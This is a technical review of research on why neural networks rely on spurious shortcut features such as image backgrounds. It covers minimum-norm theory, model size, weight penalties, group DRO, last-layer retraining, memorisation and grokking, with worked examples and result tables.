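Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data encourage use of the shortcut by making the relevant feature noisier, which it need not be in real data. They suggest that a network could also rely on the shortcut instead because using the relevant feature takes a more complex classifier with larger weights.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) developed this idea in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In photographs of cows and camels, the animal's shape determines the label, so a rule based on shape has no exceptions to memorise. But shapes vary, and separating more of them generally requires larger weights. If the background already separates most of the images, the classifier needs shape only for the few exceptions. This can take smaller weights than separating all the images by shape.

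One experiment tested linear classifiers on MNIST digits combined with one extra number that stood for a background colour. The digits were represented so that the two classes were linearly separable without the colour. The colour matched the label in 50% to 100% of the training examples, but always indicated the wrong class in testing. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the colour matched the label more often in training.

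The minimum-norm formula shows that a model can rely more on a shortcut than on a simple relevant feature that predicts the label perfectly. Take 950 majority and 50 minority examples again, but let the relevant feature always equal the label and let the shortcut take the values +10 and −10. If σ² is 400, a model that uses only the relevant feature memorises nothing and has a squared norm of 1, while the minimum-norm solution has a squared norm of 0.33. In the minimum-norm solution, the shortcut contributes 0.60 to the margin on a majority example and the relevant feature contributes 0.33. On a minority example the shortcut's contribution is −0.60, which outweighs the relevant feature's, so the model misclassifies new minority examples. If σ² is 1, the minimum-norm solution relies almost entirely on the relevant feature.

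The number of examples to memorise is therefore only an approximate guide to which rule a network settles on. It works when memorising an example takes large weights compared with using a feature. When the noise is strong, memorising 50 exceptions can take smaller weights than relying on the relevant feature. This fits the results of Puli and colleagues, whose linear models relied on a shortcut feature of large magnitude even though another feature predicted every label.

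### Separating the preferred solution from lost pressure

Unlike the lost-pressure argument, which is about when learning stops, the minimum-norm argument is about the solution that training would approach if it continued indefinitely. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that, for a linear model, this solution does not depend on the starting weights.

Both arguments predict that networks will memorise minority examples and that balancing the groups will help. In a balanced dataset, the shortcut agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so it also has no early advantage in training. The success of subsampling therefore does not support one argument over the other.

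The MNIST experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues is more informative because the max-margin classifier depends only on the training data, so the order in which a model learns features cannot explain why the classifier uses the colour. At least in linear models, a preference for small weights is enough to make a model use a shortcut.

The reweighted CelebA networks are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reweighting removes the shortcut's initial advantage in frequency, much as subsampling does, yet the wide networks still failed. Lost pressure to learn hair colour could have played a part, because reweighting also speeds up memorisation. Each image of a blond man had about 52 times the weight of an image of a non-blond woman, so the network may have memorised the blond men before it learned much about hair.

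A direct test would start with a network that fits the training set using mainly the relevant feature, then continue ordinary training on the unbalanced data. If the shortcut persists only because learning stops too early, this network should keep using the relevant feature. If training favours the shortcut, the network should gradually shift towards it, even though its training accuracy is already 100%.

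Researchers could also vary how often the relevant feature is wrong. In the worked example with σ² = 1, the shortcut fails on 50 of the 1,000 examples, and the minimum-norm solution switches from the relevant feature to the shortcut when the relevant feature fails on more than 50. The lost-pressure argument predicts that the outcome will depend on how quickly the network learns each feature and memorises the exceptions, so it does not predict a switch at that particular point. A noisier relevant feature is also slower to learn, so researchers would have to compensate, for instance by increasing that feature's scale.

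Either experiment would need long training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training on separable data as mostly increasing the size of the weights while their direction slowly rotates. At a rate of 1/log t, halving the remaining distance to the max-margin direction requires squaring the number of updates, for example from a thousand to a million. A network that kept using the relevant feature for a few hundred passes might still be moving towards the shortcut, but too slowly to matter in practice.

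## Whether larger networks rely more on shortcuts

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues (2020), larger models had higher worst-group error only when the loss gave extra weight to the minority groups. Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), models of every size did badly, and their worst-group error on artificial data was always above 48%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's argument that overparameterisation makes reliance on shortcuts worse.

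Under ERM, a small model misclassifies many minority examples even in training, because they add so little to the average loss. Reweighting corrects this, but it does not help a large model that memorises those examples. The experiments therefore show that size can stop reweighting from working, but not that larger networks rely more on shortcuts under ERM.

### Ordinary training at different sizes

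Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. Some networks were pretrained and others started from random weights. The image tasks were Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, one on blond hair and one on lipstick. In the lipstick task, earrings were the shortcut. The language task, MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are much more common in contradictions.

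Under ERM, worst-group error did not rise with size in any of these settings. Larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Networks trained from random weights did about equally badly at every size.

The difference between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch suggests that the gains come from pretraining. A larger pretrained network probably has better features for recognising birds, so it relies less on the background. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 images, which may be too few for any network to learn those features from scratch. Pham and colleagues also used the same training settings for every network size within a series, and these may have suited some sizes better than others.

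*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) supports the same conclusion in theory. It analyses regression with two groups and finds that overparameterisation generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority, though discarding majority examples still helps.

### Larger pretrained models

More recent measurements cover much larger models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 vision-language models, which match images to text. They can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a truck".

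Besides CelebA, the study used UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban car types from country ones. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both quantities and 0 means no relationship. ImageNet accuracy measures general image recognition.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
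|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 pairs, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet, but 0.6 points worse on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points worse on the worst group in UrbanCars.

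The UrbanCars average combines very different results. The pairs come from 11 sets of matched models. In all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 sets, the largest model did worse than the smallest. Among the other six sets, the largest did better in four, the same in one and worse in one. One set of three SigLIP2 models scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%, from smallest to largest. These results do not support a general rule that size helps or harms. Using a differently worded set of descriptions also raised the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19.

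The correlation between network size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and added object both matched the label, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Training-set size correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54).

Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point gain on UrbanCars to careful selection of training data, but that comparison used different models for different datasets. Elsewhere in their results, models trained on the filtered dataset DataComp-1B and models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on the worst UrbanCars group. On CelebA, the averages were 81.1% and 52.7% respectively, so filtering may help with some shortcuts and not others.

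Other studies found clearer benefits from size. In *From What to How* (2025), larger versions of CLIP, a vision-language model, were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images with misleading cues. *$A^2$* (2026) reports that DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 78.7% with 21 million parameters and 94.9% with 1.1 billion. For both versions, cropping each image to its centre, where the birds usually are, had already removed some of the background.

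A model can perform better under changed conditions without relying less on shortcuts. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that larger CLIP models performed better on rotated and similarly altered images, but it attributed the errors on such images mainly to general weaknesses rather than to backgrounds.

Larger models can also become more accurate without losing a shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models, which score AI answers by how well they match human preferences, on tasks combining images and text. Models with 8 billion parameters were more accurate than those with 2 or 4 billion, but all three sizes did poorly under the hardest distribution shifts. A training method designed to reduce reliance on text or images alone raised average accuracy under distribution shift by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points for the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter models, respectively. *When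 Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that increasing the size of language models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce the damage spurious correlations did to factual recall.

Most of these comparisons concern size rather than overparameterisation. The largest model in the study by Sarridis and colleagues had 3.6 billion parameters, while some training sets contained over 10 billion image-text pairs. Such a model may be far from fitting every training example, so its results provide little evidence about memorised exceptions.

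### How extra width can act as a penalty

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) describes a setting where overparameterisation increases shortcut use under ordinary training. Each input has a relevant part x and a shortcut part s, each containing d numbers. The label g depends on x plus random noise, while s is only correlated with x.

To measure shortcut use, they combine the shortcut part of a new example with the relevant part x̃ of an unrelated one. They then calculate how strongly the model's output varies with the first example's label:

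$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, g\big)$$

For instance, one could replace the boat in a photograph with a truck and keep the sea. If the output still favours "boat", the sea must be the cause. C is zero for a model that ignores the shortcut. Their earlier study used the backgrounds of training images to detect memorisation. C is calculated on new examples, so it measures a shortcut that many examples share.

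A larger C raises the minimum possible error when the two parts vary independently. If the outputs and the true values both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.6, this minimum is 0.4.

Ordinary linear regression learns no shortcut on average, provided there are enough examples to determine all 2d weights. Its solution is

$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top \varepsilon$$

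where Z contains the training inputs, ε is the label noise and θ* is the true set of weights, which are zero for the shortcut. The noise is unrelated to the shortcut, so its effect averages out. The regression can separate the two parts because the shortcut sometimes changes when the relevant part does not, and the label then stays the same.

A penalty on large weights changes this. Ridge regression adds λ‖θ‖² to the average squared error. The table shows the result for two inputs, a relevant number and a shortcut number, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The label equals the relevant number, and data are unlimited.

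| Penalty λ | Weight on relevant feature | Weight on shortcut | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

Splitting weight between two similar inputs gives a similar output with a smaller sum of squared weights. At λ = 10, the shortcut's weight is 88% of the relevant feature's, compared with 31% at λ = 0.1. C is low at λ = 10 only because all the outputs are small.

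Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide random-features model behaves like ridge regression. This model passes the input through p fixed random units and trains only the weights on their outputs. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, its predictions on new inputs approach those of linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

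Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function, and μ̃² measures the total strength of its nonlinear parts. The effective penalty λ̃ is positive even if λ is zero.

For d = 400 and n = 2,000, 2d/n is 0.4. The ratio μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1 for the tanh activation and 0.01 for a nearly linear one, so the effective penalties are about 0.04 and 0.004. (The paper gives the approximate values 0.05 and 0.005.) In the experiments, the tanh model learned the shortcut even without an explicit penalty, while the nearly linear model learned almost none of it.

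The extra penalty comes from the model's ability to fit examples separately. Let Φ contain the outputs of the random units for all the training examples. The similarities between examples are then approximately

$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{p} \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{ZZ^\top}{2d} + \tilde\mu^2 I$$

The ZZᵀ term comes from features that examples share, and the identity matrix I comes from a component unique to each example. The model can use this unique component to correct an example's remaining error with little effect on new inputs, so the shared features need not fit the labels exactly, just as in ridge regression. Sagawa and colleagues' linear model works similarly. Smaller weights on its shared features require larger corrections through noise, and the minimum-norm solution balances the two.

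In this theory, if λ is zero, widening the model has no effect beyond a certain width. More data reduces the effective penalty. With tanh, the formula gives an effective penalty of 0.004 when the number of examples increases from 2,000 to 20,000.

The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features or networks with ReLU activation. However, Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer ReLU networks on coloured digits and photographs of boats and trucks, and these networks used the shortcut even with almost no penalty. The comparison with linear regression also favours the smaller model, because linear regression can represent the true rule exactly. A small image network may be unable to recognise birds well, which could explain why ERM did badly on Waterbirds at every size.

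The theory also implies a trade-off between ordinary test loss and shortcut use. As λ rises from zero, test loss initially falls because a small penalty reduces the influence of random variation in the training data, but C rises over the same range. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and a relevant part whose numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, test loss is lowest at a penalty where C is positive and still increasing. Choosing the penalty by performance on i.i.d. data therefore favours some use of the shortcut.

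### Why strong penalties help some networks

This may seem to conflict with evidence that strong regularisation helps deep networks on minority groups. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, for both ERM and group DRO.

| Dataset | Training method | Worst-group test accuracy, default penalty | Worst-group test accuracy, strong penalty |
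|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | ERM | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% |

The strong penalty helped only with group DRO. It prevented both ERM and group DRO from fitting every training example. With ERM, the errors fell in the minority groups, where they add little to the average loss, and worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Under group DRO, a model cannot reach a low loss while doing badly on a small group. The penalty also made memorising harder, so learning to recognise the birds became the better way to reduce the loss.

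Bombari and Mondelli's theory concerns ERM, so the two results are compatible. Early stopping had a similar effect to the penalty, giving worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO. But the form of regularisation matters. On MultiNLI, a stronger weight penalty did not help BERT, while early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy under group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

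### When balanced data do not help

Balancing the groups stops the shortcut from predicting the label, but a network may still fail to learn the relevant feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

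Each network had 30 training runs at each shortcut ratio, the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the right label. A run succeeded if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test examples, for which the shortcut always gave the wrong label.

| Shortcut ratio | One layer, one head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
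| 50% (balanced) | 33% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 53% | 77% |

With a 90% ratio, the one-layer networks almost always kept getting nearly all the majority examples right and the minority wrong. Two-layer networks started the same way, but many later learned the sum rule.

Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the minority examples dominate the updates, as in the first half of the lost-pressure argument. But here the network has not memorised those examples, so the updates keep moving it towards the true rule. A second layer gives it the capacity to learn that rule alongside the shortcut.

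The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the difference in success rates. At a ratio of 90%, the gradient from minority examples was about 9 times as large as that from majority examples in trapped one-layer networks with one head, and 17 times as large in two-layer networks with two heads. But a gradient ratio of 9 is what one would expect in a network that has learned only the shortcut and then stopped learning. Such a network should give the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%, so each majority example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 0.1 and each minority example in proportion to 0.9. Since there are nine times as many majority examples, the two groups' total effects on the shortcut cancel out.

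Saturation also poorly explains the results from a version of the task in which the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right only 15% of the time, but in none when it was right 33% of the time, which is chance level. At 15%, the shortcut usually rules out one of the three answers but gives no information about which of the other two is correct. A network using only the shortcut would be right at most 42.5% of the time, so its losses would remain high.

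The shortcut may also teach part of the true rule. To tell whether a sum is odd, a network needs to know which of the numbers are odd. In balanced data, knowing this for only some of the numbers barely helps predict the label, so the network has little to gain from learning it. With an informative shortcut, this partial knowledge does help. Chou and Hoang measured how well attention heads encoded odd and even numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. In two-layer, two-head networks, the score was 0.80 at the point when the shortcut was strongest in runs with a 90% ratio, compared with 0.29 at the corresponding point in balanced runs. But trapped one-layer networks with one head scored 0.74, so this knowledge is not enough by itself for a network to learn the full rule.

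Giving the networks direct information about which numbers are odd would test this explanation. If balanced runs then succeeded, the benefit of imbalance would probably not extend to Waterbirds, because recognising water does not help a network learn about a bird's bill.

The failed balanced runs had not learned the shortcut. At the end of training, two-layer, two-head networks directed only 8% of their attention to the largest number, compared with 99% in one-layer, one-head networks trapped at a ratio of 90%. The two-layer networks may have memorised the training examples, since they have roughly 65,000 weights for 16,384 labels. But Chou and Hoang do not report training accuracy for these runs, so the networks may also never have fitted the data.

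In an easier version of the task that used only the numbers 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs with balanced data. The training set was the same size but could cover about 10% of the possible lists, compared with 0.5% in the original task. Balanced data can therefore be enough if the rule is easier to learn from the available examples.

A second layer helped less consistently than imbalance did. On a task combining the largest-number shortcut with remainders after division by three, a one-layer network succeeded in up to 50% of runs, while two-layer networks succeeded in at most 27%. Some successes were temporary. With a weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached perfect test accuracy at a ratio of 90%, but 15 of them later returned to near-shortcut performance. Chou and Hoang did not test the proposed mechanism by intervening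 on it, so their internal measurements show only what accompanies success.

### Changing size, balance and penalty together

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also ran this comparison on Waterbirds, varying the weight penalty from one billionth to 100 in a model with 10,000 random units. ERM did badly on the worst group at every setting, while training on balanced subsets did well at most of them. Reweighting worked best with a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, as it had on CelebA. With a strong enough penalty, larger reweighted models also did better than small ones, which did not happen on CelebA.

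The balance of the training data therefore has the most dependable effect on shortcut use, as long as the network can learn the relevant feature without the shortcut. A strong regularisation penalty can make reweighting or group DRO effective by limiting memorisation, but under ERM it may keep the network from fitting minority examples. Network size has no consistent effect of its own. A larger network can have more capacity to memorise exceptions, which weakens reweighting, but larger pretrained networks may also have better features and rely on the shortcut less.

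## Whether the relevant feature is missing, unused or learned late

Both arguments for why shortcuts and memorisation occur together suggest that a network memorises the exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature, but poor accuracy on new minority examples does not establish this. A network might misclassify a waterbird in a forest because nothing inside it responds to the bird, or because it responds to the bird but gives the forest more weight. It might also have learned to use the bird with longer training.

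Looking inside the network helps distinguish these cases. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers called its representation (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50). The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these numbers. If the representation contains information about the bird, a new last layer can use it, even if the original layer gave it little weight.

### Removing the background

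In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds. They tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
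|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey. It misclassified ordinary images because the background outweighed the bird. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a bird adds 2 to the score for the right class and a mismatched background subtracts 3, the network misclassifies the image but still recognises the same bird on grey.

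Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When birds and backgrounds matched in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. Birds therefore interfered with recognising backgrounds about as much as backgrounds had interfered with recognising birds. After pretraining, the background may have little inherent advantage over the bird.

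### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues next tested whether a different last layer could correct the errors. They trained a network with ERM, discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They fitted a new last layer by logistic regression, using held-out images with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, this balanced set had about 500 images, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the representation, so they added a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeated the fit on ten balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

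The table gives worst-group accuracy, with group DRO for comparison. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which a model can use mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with a retrained last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
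| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, as expected when a network relies less on a cue that usually works. The balanced images alone could not have taught the Waterbirds network to recognise birds. When the researchers trained all the layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

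Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO produces better representations than ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After the last layers were retrained, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed to protect minority groups beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from how its last layer weights the features.

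Weight decay showed much the same pattern. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Stronger weight decay can make the last layer rely less on the shortcut without improving the representation.

### What comes from pretraining

If retraining the last layer succeeds, the representation contains the relevant information, but that information may not have come from training on Waterbirds or CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contribution of pretraining on ImageNet from that of training on the task. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer.

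| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the task | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained network already had most of the information it needed. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with ConvNeXt Large, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species. It reached 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

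Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 6.9% to 53.9% after last-layer retraining. That is still little better than guessing, so the relevant feature was largely missing, or at least too weak for a last layer fitted to 500 images to use.

The CelebA network learned about hair colour from CelebA itself, since it reached 85.0% without pretraining. It needed hair colour to classify many ordinary images, because gender cannot distinguish the 22,880 blond women from the 71,629 non-blond women. CelebA is therefore a poor test of whether memorising 1,387 blond men stops a network from learning about hair.

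### Stronger shortcuts without pretraining

A better test uses networks trained from scratch on data where the shortcut predicts nearly every label. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

When the shortcut was right for 95% or 99% of the training images, a retrained last layer could identify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut. When the shortcut was always right, the networks scored 0% on the worst group before retraining. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

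Even these results need a baseline, because a network can pass on information that it never learned to use. The researchers therefore trained networks only on the top halves of the images, then retrained the last layer on whole images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks, so features learned from 0s and 1s were evidently useful for other simple shapes. With a perfect shortcut, training on whole images clearly beat this baseline only for the 7s and 9s, where it reached 99%. The good result for clothes is therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything about them. With 1% or 5% exceptions, training on whole images beat the baseline in all three tasks.

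One task used coloured digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour. The results suggest that the relevant feature weakens gradually as exceptions to the usual colours become rarer.

| Share of training images with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

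A network trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label reached 94.5%. At 99.5%, the original last layer therefore hardly used shape, and the representation also held less usable information about shape. The networks trained for only five passes through the data, which left little opportunity for memorisation.

### How memorisation changes the representation

The retraining experiments also provide more direct evidence about memorisation. Kirichenko and colleagues compared last layers fitted to held-out images with last layers fitted to balanced subsets of the training set. They also trained networks without the minority groups, then used examples from those groups only to fit the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

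| Examples used to fit the last layer | Minority groups used to train the other layers | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training | Yes | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training | No | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, excluding the blond men when training the earlier layers raised the final accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that training on a minority example changes its representation, so that it no longer resembles those of new examples from the same group. A last layer fitted to memorised examples then learns to recognise something that new examples lack. Their plots of the representations of Waterbirds training and test images showed this difference.

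The network trained with the blond men still reached 88.3% when its last layer was fitted to held-out images. Memorisation had therefore made the images of blond men misleading as training examples for the last layer, but had done little damage to the information the network extracted about hair from new images. Under the strong form of the lost-pressure argument, the damage should have been greater, leaving the network with a poor representation of hair colour. On Waterbirds, withholding the minority groups made almost no difference, perhaps because the features came mainly from pretraining.

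### Which layers are responsible

Retraining only the last layer cannot show how much harm the shortcut does earlier in the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured this by training different layers of the same network on different data. In their clean version of Waterbirds, the backgrounds were random. In the biased version, 127 of every 128 images had a background that matched the bird, and the rest had a random one.

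They trained the networks in parallel on the same sequence of birds, so the layers differed only in which backgrounds they had seen. They then tested every network on clean data. Let E(f, l) be the test error when the feature layers trained on data f and the last layer on data l, with c for clean and b for biased. The increase in error caused by the shortcut splits into two parts:

$$E(b,b)-E(c,c)=\big[E(b,b)-E(b,c)\big]+\big[E(b,c)-E(c,c)\big]$$

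The first part is the error that a clean last layer removes. The second is the error that remains because the feature layers have lost, or never acquired, some of the relevant information. The table gives the errors for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The two approximate figures are calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| | Last layer trained on clean data | Last layer trained on biased data |
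|---|---|---|
| Feature layers trained on clean data | 2.1% | About 2.2% |
| Feature layers trained on biased data | About 7.4% | 18.2% |

A clean last layer removed about two thirds of the extra error. Across four architectures and three tasks, it removed between 67% and 88% for pretrained networks with a shortcut of this strength. Most of the relevant information was therefore present but unused, and a smaller part was missing.

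In the top row, the error hardly rose when the last layer was trained on biased data but received features from clean layers. The failure requires both a representation in which the shortcut is prominent and a last layer that relies on it, so correcting either one removes most of the error.

The researchers also divided each network into six blocks to see where the shortcut becomes prominent. A small digit stamped on the corner of an image became prominent mostly in the early or middle blocks, depending on the architecture, while gender in CelebA did so mostly in the block before the last layer. Loss of relevant information was concentrated near the end of the network in every case. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this loss "forgetting", but they measure it against a network trained on clean data, so a network trained from scratch may never have had the information.

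Tsoy and Konstantinov's results for networks trained from scratch differ from those of Kirichenko and colleagues. On Waterbirds, training a new last layer on images with random backgrounds removed 66% of the extra error in Tsoy and Konstantinov's ResNet-18, which implies an average accuracy of about 83%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached an average of only 62.6% after retraining the last layer. One likely reason is that Tsoy and Konstantinov used the whole training set and trained the new layer throughout training, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 images at the end. Whether a feature looks missing or unused can therefore depend on how much data the new last layer gets.

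### Channels tied to minority examples

In their Waterbirds network, You and colleagues zeroed as many as three channels, choosing those with the largest weights or those on which a group's loss depended most. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and by up to 2.15 points in the majority groups.

If a channel stores details of particular training images, removing it should affect performance on those images more than on new ones. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, from removing channels chosen by the size of their weights.

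| Channels set to zero | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

Waterbirds on land show the expected pattern, but the training set contains only 56 of them, so a 10.72-point change in training accuracy amounts to six images. The results for landbirds on water are less clear. Removing three channels changed accuracy more on the test images than on the training images.

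You et al. conclude that networks memorise minority examples in a few channels, and that this helps to explain why training accuracy is high and test accuracy low. But their network correctly classified only 47.83% of the landbirds on water and 69.64% of the waterbirds on land in its training set, and its test accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points lower in each group. The average memorisation score was therefore 0.12 to 0.13 in both groups, compared with about 0.4 for the worst group of the ResNet-50 that had fitted all its training data.

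Memorisation cannot explain errors on images that the network failed to memorise. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the network depended heavily on a few channels to classify some of the minority images it got right.

Small margins could also explain this. Minority images probably had smaller margins than majority images, so a modest disturbance was more likely to change the network's answer on them. New minority images should then have been fragile too, so the stable test accuracy for waterbirds on land favours memorisation, although the results for landbirds on water do not.

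You et al. then trained networks to depend less on these channels. They copied the network, removed the 0.01% of channels with the largest weights from the copy, and trained the original to produce representations similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, a gain of 16.9 points. However, the method also replaced cross-entropy with squared error, and with cross-entropy the gain was 7.3 points. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on the choice of loss, so the improvement is weak evidence that the channels caused the original errors.

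### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training data first and learn the general rule much later, a pattern called grokking. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small sets of calculations. A well-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed value, so 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network soon fitted all the training sums, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for thousands more passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%.

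The final network treated numbers as angles. To add a and b, it effectively gave each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. By combining several values of k, the network made the correct answer stand out from the others.

This mechanism developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy rose sharply only towards the end, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For part of the delay, the network already represented the general rule, but memorisation obscured it. A network can therefore learn the relevant feature gradually even when its accuracy improves suddenly.

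### Why weight decay favours the general rule

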